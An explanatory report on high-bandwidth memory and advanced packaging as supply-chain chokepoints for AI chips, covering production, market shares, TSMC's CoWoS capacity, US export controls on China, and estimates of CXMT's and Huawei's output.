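# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as chokepoints in AI chip production

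## What are HBM and advanced packaging, who makes them, and why are they scarce?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several thin pieces of silicon, stacked and placed close beside the processor that uses it. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins this memory and the processor into one component. The leading chips for training and running large AI models depend on both.

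SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell practically all of the world's HBM. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most AI processors, also does most of the advanced packaging. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is trying to produce its own. The effect of such restrictions depends on how hard HBM and advanced packaging are to produce and how few firms can produce them.

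### Why AI chips wait for data

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc (a wafer) and cut the disc into pieces (dies). A processor die does arithmetic quickly but has room for only a little data. The processor has to fetch the rest from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, before using it.

Moving data from memory to the chip is often the slowest part of running an AI model. A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. A model of the simplest design uses every parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so the chip has to fetch all of them from memory each time, but it performs only about two arithmetic operations on each one.

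Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second, is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. One stack of HBM3E, the generation that now earns most HBM revenue, has 1,024 data wires, each carrying up to 9.2 gigabits per second. At eight bits to the byte, that is about 1.2 terabytes per second. A channel of DDR5, the current standard for memory modules in PCs and servers, has 64 data wires, which deliver about 51 gigabytes per second when each runs at 6.4 gigabits per second. The HBM stack is about 23 times as fast, mostly because it has 16 times as many wires. Each wire is only about 1.4 times as fast.

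A model with 30 billion one-byte parameters takes up 30 gigabytes, which fits in one large HBM3E stack. Reading the model once takes about 25 milliseconds from the stack and nearly 600 milliseconds from the DDR5 channel. Each token requires a full read, which limits output to about 39 tokens per second with HBM and fewer than two with DDR5. The 60 billion operations for each token take about 0.06 milliseconds on a processor that performs a quadrillion operations per second, roughly the class of Nvidia's H100. Even with HBM, such a processor would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

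Operators partly get around this by processing many users' requests together, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But each conversation also needs its own memory, and once the memory is full, the operator can't add more users. Chip designers therefore want memory stacks that are larger as well as faster.

Adding more ordinary memory is not a practical substitute for HBM, because memory modules sit several centimetres from the processor and a circuit board has no room for enough wires to connect them. Matching the bandwidth of a single HBM3E stack would take 23 DDR5 channels, and Nvidia's B300 carries eight stacks. HBM sits millimetres from the processor and bypasses the board, using wiring far finer than any circuit board allows.

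### From wafer to finished chip

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers, and much of the manufacturing process is the same as for ordinary memory. The main difference is the through-silicon via (TSV), a vertical copper connection through a die. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes deep into the silicon, coats their walls with an insulator and fills them with copper. The vias take up area that could hold memory cells, so a wafer gives fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM.

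At this point the copper vias still end inside the silicon. The manufacturer fixes the wafer to a stiff carrier, because thin silicon bends and cracks easily, then grinds down the back of the wafer until the vias reach both faces and only a few hundredths of a millimetre of silicon remain.

The memory maker next cuts out the memory dies and stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them on a base die, which manages data traffic with the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the one beneath, and resin fills the gaps. Hybrid bonding, a newer method, joins dies copper to copper without solder, which allows far denser connections. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* presents it as becoming essential as the industry moves to HBM4 and to sixteen-die stacks, which run hotter and are harder to make without faults. The memory maker then tests the finished stack and ships it to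 the packager.

For the last stage, TSMC uses a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). TSMC places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board whose coarser wiring connects to the rest of the computer. Conventional packaging cannot provide connections as dense as the interposer's, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

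A fault does more damage the later it is found. If a test finds a bad die before stacking, the manufacturer loses only that die. After bonding, one bad die or joint can spoil a whole stack of otherwise good dies, so small failure rates add up quickly. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, about 69% of twelve-layer stacks and 61% of sixteen-layer stacks come out good. These figures are only illustrative, since memory makers do not publish their losses layer by layer, but they are close to the one estimate in circulation. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that SK Hynix, the market leader, has a yield of around 70% (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Yield is the share of units that meet specification, and the manufacturer has to rework or discard the rest.

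A fault in CoWoS is rarer but more expensive, because it can ruin the processor and every stack beside it, all of which had passed their own tests. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, put TSMC's yield above 98% in May. At 98%, two packages in every hundred fail, and if each holds eight stacks, sixteen good stacks can be lost. A packager with less practice would waste much more memory, and in a shortage the memory may be harder to replace than the processor.

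### Who makes them

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each company's share of HBM revenue by quarter. The rows do not always add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| July to September 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| October to December 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| January to March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
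| April to June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung more than doubled its HBM market share in a year, mostly at SK Hynix's expense, and Counterpoint expects it to gain more as it ships HBM4. Supply is more evenly split than it was in 2025, but buyers still have only three suppliers. The same three firms lead in ordinary DRAM, with 87% of that market in the second quarter of 2026. CXMT came fourth in DRAM, with 10%, but does not appear in the HBM figures.

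TSMC's position in packaging comes from CoWoS, the technology that today's leading AI chips use to combine processor and memory. TSMC usually also makes the processor dies, so a designer such as Nvidia depends on one company for two successive steps. Other firms can do parts of the packaging work, and some are now taking orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill.

### How the tightest input changed

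In May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the components that four US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025. The estimates show which part of the supply chain limited AI chip production at different times.

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share settled at roughly 80 to 85%. Memory became the main constraint during 2025. The designers' share of world HBM supply jumped in the first quarter and kept rising, and by the second half they were using nearly all of it. Epoch AI attributes this to US export controls, which largely closed a Chinese market that had been a major buyer in 2024, and to growing American demand, because newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, compared with 141 gigabytes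 of HBM on its earlier H200.

Factories making processor (logic) wafers were also busy, but an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment buy them too. Nearly all HBM and CoWoS output already went into AI chips, so there were almost no buyers outside AI to outbid, and more supply had to wait for more factories. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious constraint as AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which TSMC has already struggled to supply in sufficient quantity.

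The four designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component spending rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to equip them.

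HBM prices fell year on year in the second quarter of 2026 while ordinary DRAM prices surged, according to Counterpoint figures in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. The fall does not necessarily mean that the HBM shortage is easing, because older HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4, which should sell for more, launched late. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, following those of ordinary DRAM. The two products compete for the same wafers, and the DRAM market as a whole grew by 385% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Memory makers therefore have little reason to move more wafers to HBM unless it earns them more than ordinary DRAM.

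### TSMC's expansion and the alternatives

The easing in packaging did not last. In July 2026 TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that "packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest part of TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) that the shortage had spread upstream to production equipment and downstream to substrates and packaging materials. Wei said the machines that test finished chips were also in short supply.

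TSMC did not give a figure for CoWoS output on the July call. The numbers in circulation are supply-chain reports, and they need some caution:

- about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, rising to 260,000 in 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews;
- at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, which Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes to "market chatter".

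The figures are consistent with one another, though they may come from the same few equipment suppliers. TSMC itself has confirmed its spending plans. It raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, of which 10 to 20%, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It is building 13 plants in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging. It also announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, partly for packaging, but gave no timetable.

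Even if TSMC doubles its output of wafers, it will not double its output of AI chips, because the packages are growing. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC is developing packages of 9 and 14 reticles, according to *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a HardverFokusz.hu article on TSMC's packaging prices. By area, a standard 300-millimetre wafer fits at most nine 9-reticle interposers or five 14-reticle ones, before any loss at its round edge. Larger packages with more HBM also slow the machines down and take longer to test. The wait for new equipment is six to eight months according to HardverFokusz.hu, and at least seven to nine according to Chen's July report. A new plant takes about three years to reach full output. Wei told analysts that TSMC is developing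 a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, and that the alternative needs about another year before customers can use it in production.

Scarcity may now be starting to affect the price of CoWoS. TSMC is considering an increase of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (October 2026). This is also a supply-chain report, relayed by TrendForce, and TSMC has not confirmed it. In July, Wei said that TSMC does not raise prices suddenly, because its customers have to survive. He also joked about envying memory companies' 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%.

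Buyers who cannot get enough CoWoS are looking for alternatives. The best known is Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB). Intel sets small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two dies need to connect, instead of placing one large interposer under all the dies. AsiaAI.FYI describes a newer version, EMIB-T, as an option for Google's and Amazon's custom AI chips, and reports that orders are also going to Amkor, an American contract packager, and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's partners among contract assembly and test firms (OSATs) are adding capacity too.

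Wei welcomed the competition, and he has a commercial reason to mean it. TSMC earns most of its revenue from making wafers, and customers can't use a processor die that nobody can package. If Intel packages dies that TSMC has made, TSMC sells more wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) notes reports that EMIB is gaining ground, but none of these reports gives a volume for Intel or Amkor to compare with TSMC's 130,000 wafers a month.

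### Shortage and chokepoint

HBM is currently in shortage and is also a chokepoint, which makes the two easy to confuse. In a shortage, buyers want more than the factories can supply, so all of them wait or pay more. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms that a government with power over them can deny its output to particular buyers.

A component can be scarce without being a chokepoint. Wei said in July that the chips that manage electrical power in AI data centres are scarce, but many firms, including some in China, can make them with technology that is more than twenty years old. Leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025 was closer to a chokepoint without a shortage. An American AI company could get more wafers by paying more, while a company that TSMC had to refuse had almost no other supplier.

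New factories end a shortage whoever owns them, but they weaken a chokepoint only if their owner is beyond the reach of the government imposing the controls. Intel and Amkor are American and UMC is Taiwanese, so their extra capacity helps Google or Amazon but does little for a Chinese chip designer under US restrictions. The same is true of Samsung's gains in HBM.

While a shortage lasts, it also reduces the sales that suppliers lose to a ban. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have been able to sell everything they make, so another customer will take any stack that they are barred from selling to China. But high prices also weaken the ban, because they make smuggling more profitable and help a newcomer survive poor yields. If supply catches up with demand after 2027, the chokepoint would still exist, but the three suppliers would have stacks to spare. Complying with the ban would then cost them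 sales, which would give them a stronger commercial interest in the Chinese market.

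## What do the US controls cover, and how has HBM reached China since?

The United States brought HBM under export control in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule requires a licence to ship HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. By default, the bureau refuses the licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of those places, and approves it for other buyers, such as a Korean company with a plant in China. Shipments to Chinese companies' branches abroad also need a licence.

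### Which memory needs a licence

The US controls cover memory according to its bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence, and every HBM stack in production in late 2024 was above that threshold. A chip designer could easily have got around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks, each smaller and slower. Shrinking a stack and its bandwidth in proportion leaves the density unchanged.

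The table gives the density for three generations, assuming a round 100 square millimetres per stack. Real footprints vary somewhat by generation and maker. The HBM2E row uses the approximate bandwidth of the stacks in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025.

| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 100 mm² | Area at which density falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 2.6 | 128 mm² |
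| HBM2E | 400 | 4.0 | 200 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,178 | 11.8 | 589 mm² |

An HBM3E stack would fall outside the control only if it covered more than two-thirds of a reticle, which has an area of 858 square millimetres. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. A whole DDR5 channel, at 51 gigabytes per second, would exceed it only if the channel fitted into less than 26 square millimetres.

Some older HBM can still go to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* applies to stacks with a density below 3.3, and only HBM2 is below that limit in the table. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, sell directly to the company designing the chip, and ship directly to the packaging site. The finished chip must also fall below the performance limits for restricted AI chips.

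If the packager is Chinese, it has to return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks in them before passing them on to the buyer. If the count differs from the number it sent by more than 1%, the seller must stop further shipments until it can explain the difference, and it has 60 days to report a difference it can't explain. A Chinese company could use the exception for a modest networking chip, for example, but it doesn't help anyone building a competitor to Nvidia.

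### How the rule reaches Korean factories

The bureau controls HBM through a foreign direct product rule, because most of the HBM that China wants comes from South Korea and a ban on exports from the United States would have achieved little. Under the rule, the United States claims control over a product made abroad if the product comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does. American machines are so common in chip factories that the bureau presumes every chipmaker uses at least one. A stack that SK Hynix makes in Korea therefore needs a US licence before it can go to Huawei.

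Samsung had the most to lose from the controls. China accounted for 20% of its HBM revenue in 2024, according to Ray Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, written just after the announcement. SK Hynix and Micron sold mostly to Nvidia and other customers outside China. The rule's worldwide reach is still in force. In November 2026 the bureau formally repealed much of an unenforced Biden-era rule on AI chips but kept this part, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

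### Restrictions on making HBM in China

The December 2024 rule also made it harder for China to produce HBM itself. US controls already restricted equipment sales to factories making "advanced" DRAM, which the bureau had defined as DRAM with a half-pitch (a measure of circuit line spacing) of 18 nanometres or less. A manufacturer could stay outside that definition by stacking dies with coarser lines. The new definition covers any DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

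The second measure divides the capacity of the whole stack by the area of its base. A single 16-gigabit die with an area of 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is under the limit. A stack of eight has a density of 1.28, more than four times the limit. A factory making the stack now counts as advanced even if each die is under the limit on its own.

The rule also restricts the machines that make through-silicon vias. It covers etching tools that can quickly cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and tools that strip silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the copper. Two more foreign direct product rules extend US control to chipmaking machines built abroad. A machine can fall under these rules just because it contains a chip made with US technology, as practically all modern machines do.

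### What the rule left open

Companies in Japan, the Netherlands and some other allied countries are largely exempt from the new US equipment rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that their governments have the authority to control key equipment themselves. Those governments' controls have not always matched the US ones. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chip production lists via-etching tools from the American firm Lam Research as controlled, but not those from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell older immersion DUV lithography machines to China. The US rules also left out tools for hybrid bonding.

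A more surprising omission is CXMT, the company most likely to give China its own HBM. It was not among the 140 companies that the bureau added to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, the day it issued the HBM rule. American companies need a special licence to do business with a listed firm, and the bureau seldom grants one. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary by Grunewald and Akula, the omission followed extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. The bureau reportedly considered listing CXMT in May 2025, then seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks with China.

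The lobbying story is plausible, because Tokyo Electron sells to CXMT and had an interest in the outcome. But it comes from a piece arguing for tighter controls, and neither government has confirmed it. CXMT is already subject to the controls on advanced DRAM factories and etching tools, which apply to all Chinese companies. Listing CXMT would extend the licence requirement to all its other purchases of US-controlled goods.

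The rule also doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Separate controls apply to those chips, based mainly on the processor's performance. An HBM stack that needs a licence when shipped alone may therefore need none when packaged with a slow enough processor.

In January 2025 the bureau added a due-diligence rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and for packagers. Both must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has US approval or they can show otherwise. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company to obtain about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024, which showed why such checks might be needed. Packagers are a sensible place to check because they handle both the processor and the HBM.

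Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives has called on the government to enforce the rule. One lawmaker's complaint is weak evidence of how companies behave, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has since tightened the rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country for which AI chips require a licence.

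### The stockpile

Chinese companies had time to buy HBM before the controls took effect, because the US government signalled for nine months that they were coming and then allowed nearly another month for compliance. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement. Chinese companies then obtained another 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion, before the compliance deadline.

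Epoch AI also estimates the stockpile at about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Neither source gives shipping records, and both may be drawing on the same industry analysts, so their agreement adds only limited support. As a rough cross-check, Wang notes that Chinese AI chips accounted for only about 1% of the world's HBM consumption in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a fifth of Samsung's HBM revenue coming from China unless most of the memory was stockpiled.

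An Ascend 910C carries eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 2 million Ascend chips and estimates how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or about 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made roughly 300,000 of the older Ascend 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C.
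- One package in five failed, so this production used up about 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

The last figure depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had enough for only about 150,000 more chips. Either way, Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, which doesn't suit Huawei's newer HBM-based chip, the Ascend 950DT.

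### Diversion

Some HBM has reached China illegally or through loopholes since the controls began. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that this route had closed, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but AI Frontiers thinks diversion by other routes is likely. Foreign HBM is much better than anything China makes, and the bureau has few staff to police the trade.

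Epoch AI has tried to estimate the volume of smuggled HBM from the published revenues of distributors that allegedly sell restricted HBM to China. It treats any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80% goes to Huawei. For 2026, it estimates that this would supply enough HBM for 80,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects Huawei to make.

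Epoch AI calls this estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. A distributor's revenue can rise for many reasons. A surge in memory prices, which is especially relevant in 2026, raises revenue even if the distributor ships no more than before.

Smuggling more HBM would help Huawei but would not bring it level with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered a 2028 scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion. It regards this as implausible, but even then Huawei's computing output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

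### HBM inside Nvidia's chips

China has also received HBM with the US government's approval. In late 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of HBM in its package. The chips pass through the United States on the way so that the government can collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

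In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). This was largely because Beijing refused most deliveries. Washington was apparently not reluctant to allow the sales, since three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

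China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the third quarter and announced in November that it was no longer shipping them.

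At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales equals 80,000 H200s, which contain about 11 million gigabytes of HBM. That is roughly 5% of the stockpile's 208 million or so gigabytes, though the H200s' memory is newer and faster. Huawei cannot readily use this memory, because an H200's stacks are bonded in place beside Nvidia's processor. The sales therefore give Chinese AI companies more computing power without easing Huawei's shortage.

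Supporters of the sales see this as an advantage because Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's, which leaves Huawei with less revenue and experience. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". AI Frontiers adds that the strategy only works with strict HBM controls, since Huawei could otherwise make enough good chips to compete with the H200.

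Opponents of selling the H200 to China want to keep computing power away from Chinese AI developers and preserve the American lead. The H200 has much higher memory bandwidth than Chinese chips, so each one sold makes up for some of the HBM that the controls keep out. The exported chips also use memory that American buyers could have had during a shortage.

The supporters' argument has a short-term weakness. HBM supply limits Huawei's output, and Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make, so it can probably sell every chip even if the H200 is available. In that case, H200s add to China's computing power and displace very few Huawei chips. Beijing's behaviour also fits the argument poorly. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's.

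Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and so use HBM that never enters China. The November 2026 rule restricts this by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives in the rule's own unit of processing performance, is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The new restriction does not apply to HBM sold separately, which remains under the 2024 rule.

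### Proposals for tighter controls

AI Frontiers proposes closing most of the gaps. The United States would add CXMT to the Entity List, restrict hybrid-bonding tools, and press the Netherlands to stop servicing the lithography machines ASML has already sold to China. It would also announce future controls with as little warning as possible. To deter smuggling, the bureau would warn companies about HBM packaged for easy removal, and Congress would fund rewards for whistleblowers and raise the bureau's budget by 60%, to $303 million.

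Shorter notice would probably have made the largest difference in 2024, since more than half of the estimated stockpile arrived in the final month. But acting quickly leaves less time to win allies' support, which the equipment proposals depend on. Under its export law, Japan's government has less power than Washington to target a particular foreign company. AI Frontiers suggests withdrawing Japan's exemption as a last resort, but this would risk a dispute with a country whose cooperation the controls need. Listing CXMT would also take time to have an effect. One analysis found that the company has probably stored enough equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027.

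The US has meanwhile loosened its policy on the Entity List. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. It suspended the rule for a year that November as part of trade talks with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can still use an unlisted subsidiary to buy some goods that it could not buy itself. This matters more for equipment and materials than for HBM, because selling HBM to any buyer in China requires a licence.

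## How close is China to making enough HBM of its own?

China can make HBM, but far less than its AI chip designers need. CXMT reached trial production of HBM3E by August 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

### CXMT's path to HBM3E

Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, and the city government of Hefei in eastern China launched CXMT in 2016. As Wang, Xie and Patel recount in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026), the company built on the technology of Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT says it obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It later licensed many of Qimonda's patents. It also hired engineers from Qimonda, American chip companies and South Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees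 with leaking technology to CXMT. Hefei's state investors paid 80% of the cost of the first phase and kept funding the company through nearly ten years of losses.

CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of world DRAM revenue. It has progressed more slowly in HBM. In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was making HBM2, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016. It also reported that CXMT was skipping HBM2E to work on HBM3.

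Zuhair's *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* reports that CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, but according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, the project slipped to the second half of 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delay to technical barriers and to government pressure to use Chinese suppliers. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply even eight-layer HBM3 reliably. They saw a growing chance that it would skip to HBM3E, because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

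The Information reported in August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities (*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). This was "risk production", an early run before customers have approved the product. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it commercially in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

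Reuters reported in October that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests, and that one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT planned to start limited production within two months. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in early December that production had begun, but named no source and gave no volume.

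### Why so few stacks work

Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specification, according to Reuters, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One reason is that small failure rates compound in a tall stack. If each bond succeeds 98% of the time, all the bonds hold in 85% of eight-layer stacks and 78% of twelve-layer ones. If 1% of the stacked dies are also bad, the share of stacks with no defects falls to 79% and 70%.

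CXMT loses more dies before stacking than during it. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of its dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass their tests on the wafer, partly because HBM dies are larger and must perform better than ordinary memory dies. They estimate that 70% of the stacks made from the good dies survive assembly, during which the thinned dies can crack, warp or bond badly. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall yield of about 25%.

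A 70% survival rate over eight layers works out at about 96% per layer. At that rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would drop to about 20%. Wang and colleagues expected HBM3E to be harder to make than HBM3, so the range Reuters reported four months later is no worse than their estimate. Neither source gives CXMT's own figures.

At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make about 32 memory dies for every good eight-layer stack. SK Hynix, at 70%, needs about 11, assuming the two yields cover the same steps. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that the memory dies, the base die and the packaging will each hold CXMT back at different generations of HBM.

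Ordinary DRAM also earns CXMT higher margins than HBM at present, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. The prospectus for its stock market listing includes no dedicated HBM project. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to move more wafers to HBM mainly because the Chinese government wants it to.

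### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI has modelled what this means for Huawei, using SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's wafer starts for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects these to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker in Wuhan, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

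Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip. A chip finished in July 2026 therefore contains memory started in February, when CXMT was producing well below its year-end rate. This lag and the treatment of SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates together reduce the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei AI chips, most of which do not use Chinese HBM:

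| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, all with HBM. In this estimate, it makes only 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, so all the growth in its total output comes from the 950PR.

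Epoch AI compares companies by converting their chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing output. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips equal 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. The measure is based on peak arithmetic speed and excludes software, where Nvidia is also ahead.

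The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Each 950DT carries four stacks, so 240,000 chips need 960,000 good stacks, or 1.2 million if one package in five fails. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that no Chinese company had HBM in volume by late November. Downing also notes that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, so some of the memory may come from elsewhere. A lower figure would barely change the conclusion, because a 950DT has only about half the computing power of an H100, and without the 240,000 chips Huawei's output would still be about 3.3% of Nvidia's.

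### Why more memory won't close the gap

Epoch AI also calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have about 200 times as much total computing power in 2026. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM, after allowing for yields, and its chips would provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory.

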